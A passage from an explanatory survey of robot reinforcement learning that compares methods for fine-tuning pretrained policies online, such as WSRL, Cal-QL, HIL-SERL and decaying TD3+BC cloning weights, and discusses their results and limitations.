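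| Method | Pretrained networks | Old data during practice | Constraint during practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWAC | Yes | Yes | Weighted cloning of the whole buffer |
| Cal-QL | Yes | Yes | CQL's penalty with a floor |
| RLPD | No | Half of each batch | None |
| WSRL | Yes | No | None |

WSRL generally learned faster than Cal-QL and RLPD in simulation, even though those two methods kept the old data. Its pretrained critic helped most in AntMaze, where the data cover many states and actions. On Adroit and Kitchen, the critic helped little and the pretrained policy mattered more. Human demonstrations usually have narrow coverage, so a good cloned policy may help more than a critic trained on the same data.

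### Practice and human corrections on real robots

Zhou and colleagues also tested WSRL on a real robot arm that had to insert a block with pegs into matching holes. The offline data were about 17,000 transitions (28 minutes at ten actions per second) from an earlier reinforcement learning run. After offline training with Cal-QL, the arm succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After 18 more minutes with WSRL, including 11 for the initial runs, it succeeded in all 20.

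The WSRL experiment used *SERL* (2024) for comparison, a software package for real robots that uses RLPD as its main algorithm. Given the same previously collected data, SERL failed all 20 trials after 50 minutes, often drifting away from familiar positions and stalling. WSRL's 20 successes in a row are strong evidence that its policy improved, though its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 86%. The comparison covers only one task and no human demonstrations, so it does not show that WSRL is generally better for human data.

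In human-in-the-loop systems, a person can take control while the robot practices. The best known is HIL-SERL, from *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024). It stores the initial demonstrations and the person's later corrections in replay buffers and learns from them together with the robot's own attempts.

Corrections show the robot how to recover from mistakes. Initial demonstrations lack this information because a skilled operator seldom lets the gripper drift into an awkward position. A correction begins where the policy has gone wrong, so it addresses the drift that makes cloned policies fail, and the person doesn't have to guess beforehand which recoveries the robot will need.

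But corrections can also distort the critic's value estimates. Suppose the gripper starts to tip the can, and a person takes over and saves the attempt. A ten-step target would credit the tipping movement with the value of the state that the person restored. A one-step target avoids this because it evaluates the policy's own next action. But if people always step in early, the data never include the can falling, so the critic has to estimate how bad the mistake was without seeing its outcome. Letting the robot fail sometimes, where failure is safe, gives it better data.

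A more recent system, *ReF-HIL* (2026), shapes the critic around the neighborhoods of human actions. Its experiments use a UR5e arm on five real tasks, including precise assembly and handling deformable objects. Each task starts with 20 successful demonstrations, after which the robot practices while a person corrects it with a SpaceMouse, a handheld controller. The comparison includes HIL-SERL and measures autonomous success, human intervention and execution speed. Success rate alone is not enough, because a system can reach a high rate during training if a person rescues it often. The paper also tests the final policies without human intervention.

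Researchers have extended the approach to vision-language-action models. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes ConRFT, which fine-tunes these models with behavior cloning and Q-learning, and HAPO, which uses human interventions to steer them away from bad movements. According to the paper, these systems are limited because they have to learn the whole task by reinforcement learning, including stages such as approaching an object, and do not explicitly account for changes in the camera images.

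### When imperfect demonstrations limit the policy

Poor demonstrations need not limit the final policy if the learner uses them only as data. The block-stacking study also tested a simpler task, sliding a puck to a target. Only 7 of the 100 demonstrations succeeded, but the trained policy far outperformed cloning. In *Road Runner*, DQfD's demonstrations scored at most 20,200 points, but it still matched a Q-learning agent that had found a very different, superhuman strategy.

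As in offline training, if the demonstrations include poor actions, a cloning penalty with a fixed weight keeps the policy from becoming optimal, however long it trains online.

Beeson and Montana (2022) therefore gradually weaken the cloning term in *Improving TD3-BC*. They pretrain TD3+BC with a cloning weight α of 0.4, where a larger α tightens the constraint, then reduce it exponentially to 0.2 over 245,000 steps of online training. The average score rose from 61.8 to 91.9 on six locomotion datasets from mediocre policies, and from 106.4 to 109.5 on three expert datasets, where there was less room to improve. Performance seldom dropped sharply, but on the Hopper dataset that mixes mediocre and expert behavior, it took almost all of online training to stabilize. They did not report a run with α held fixed, so part of the gain may come from the new experience alone. They also tested only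 tasks with frequent rewards, where exploration depends least on demonstrations.

A fixed schedule like this one or DAPG's does not depend on the critic's value estimates, but it can end too early on a hard task or too late on an easy one. The critic-based filter adapts to each state, but it can err when the critic overestimates an action's value. Fading out the demonstrations' influence makes most sense once the robot regularly succeeds by itself, because practice then provides the rewards that originally only the demonstrations contained.

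Gao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Online Reinforcement Learning via Bidirectional Behavior Prior Distillation*, argue that policies guided by a fixed dataset can't exceed its quality. DQfD and DDPGfD both surpassed some of their demonstrators, so this is too strong as a general claim, but it is a fair warning about methods that keep pulling the policy toward a cloned model. Their method uses no demonstrations. It trains a generative model on the robot's recent experience, steers that model toward actions with high Q-values, and has the actor imitate a generated action only if the critic rates it above the actor's own. The generative model can therefore improve as the robot practices, but the robot has to find its first reward without help.
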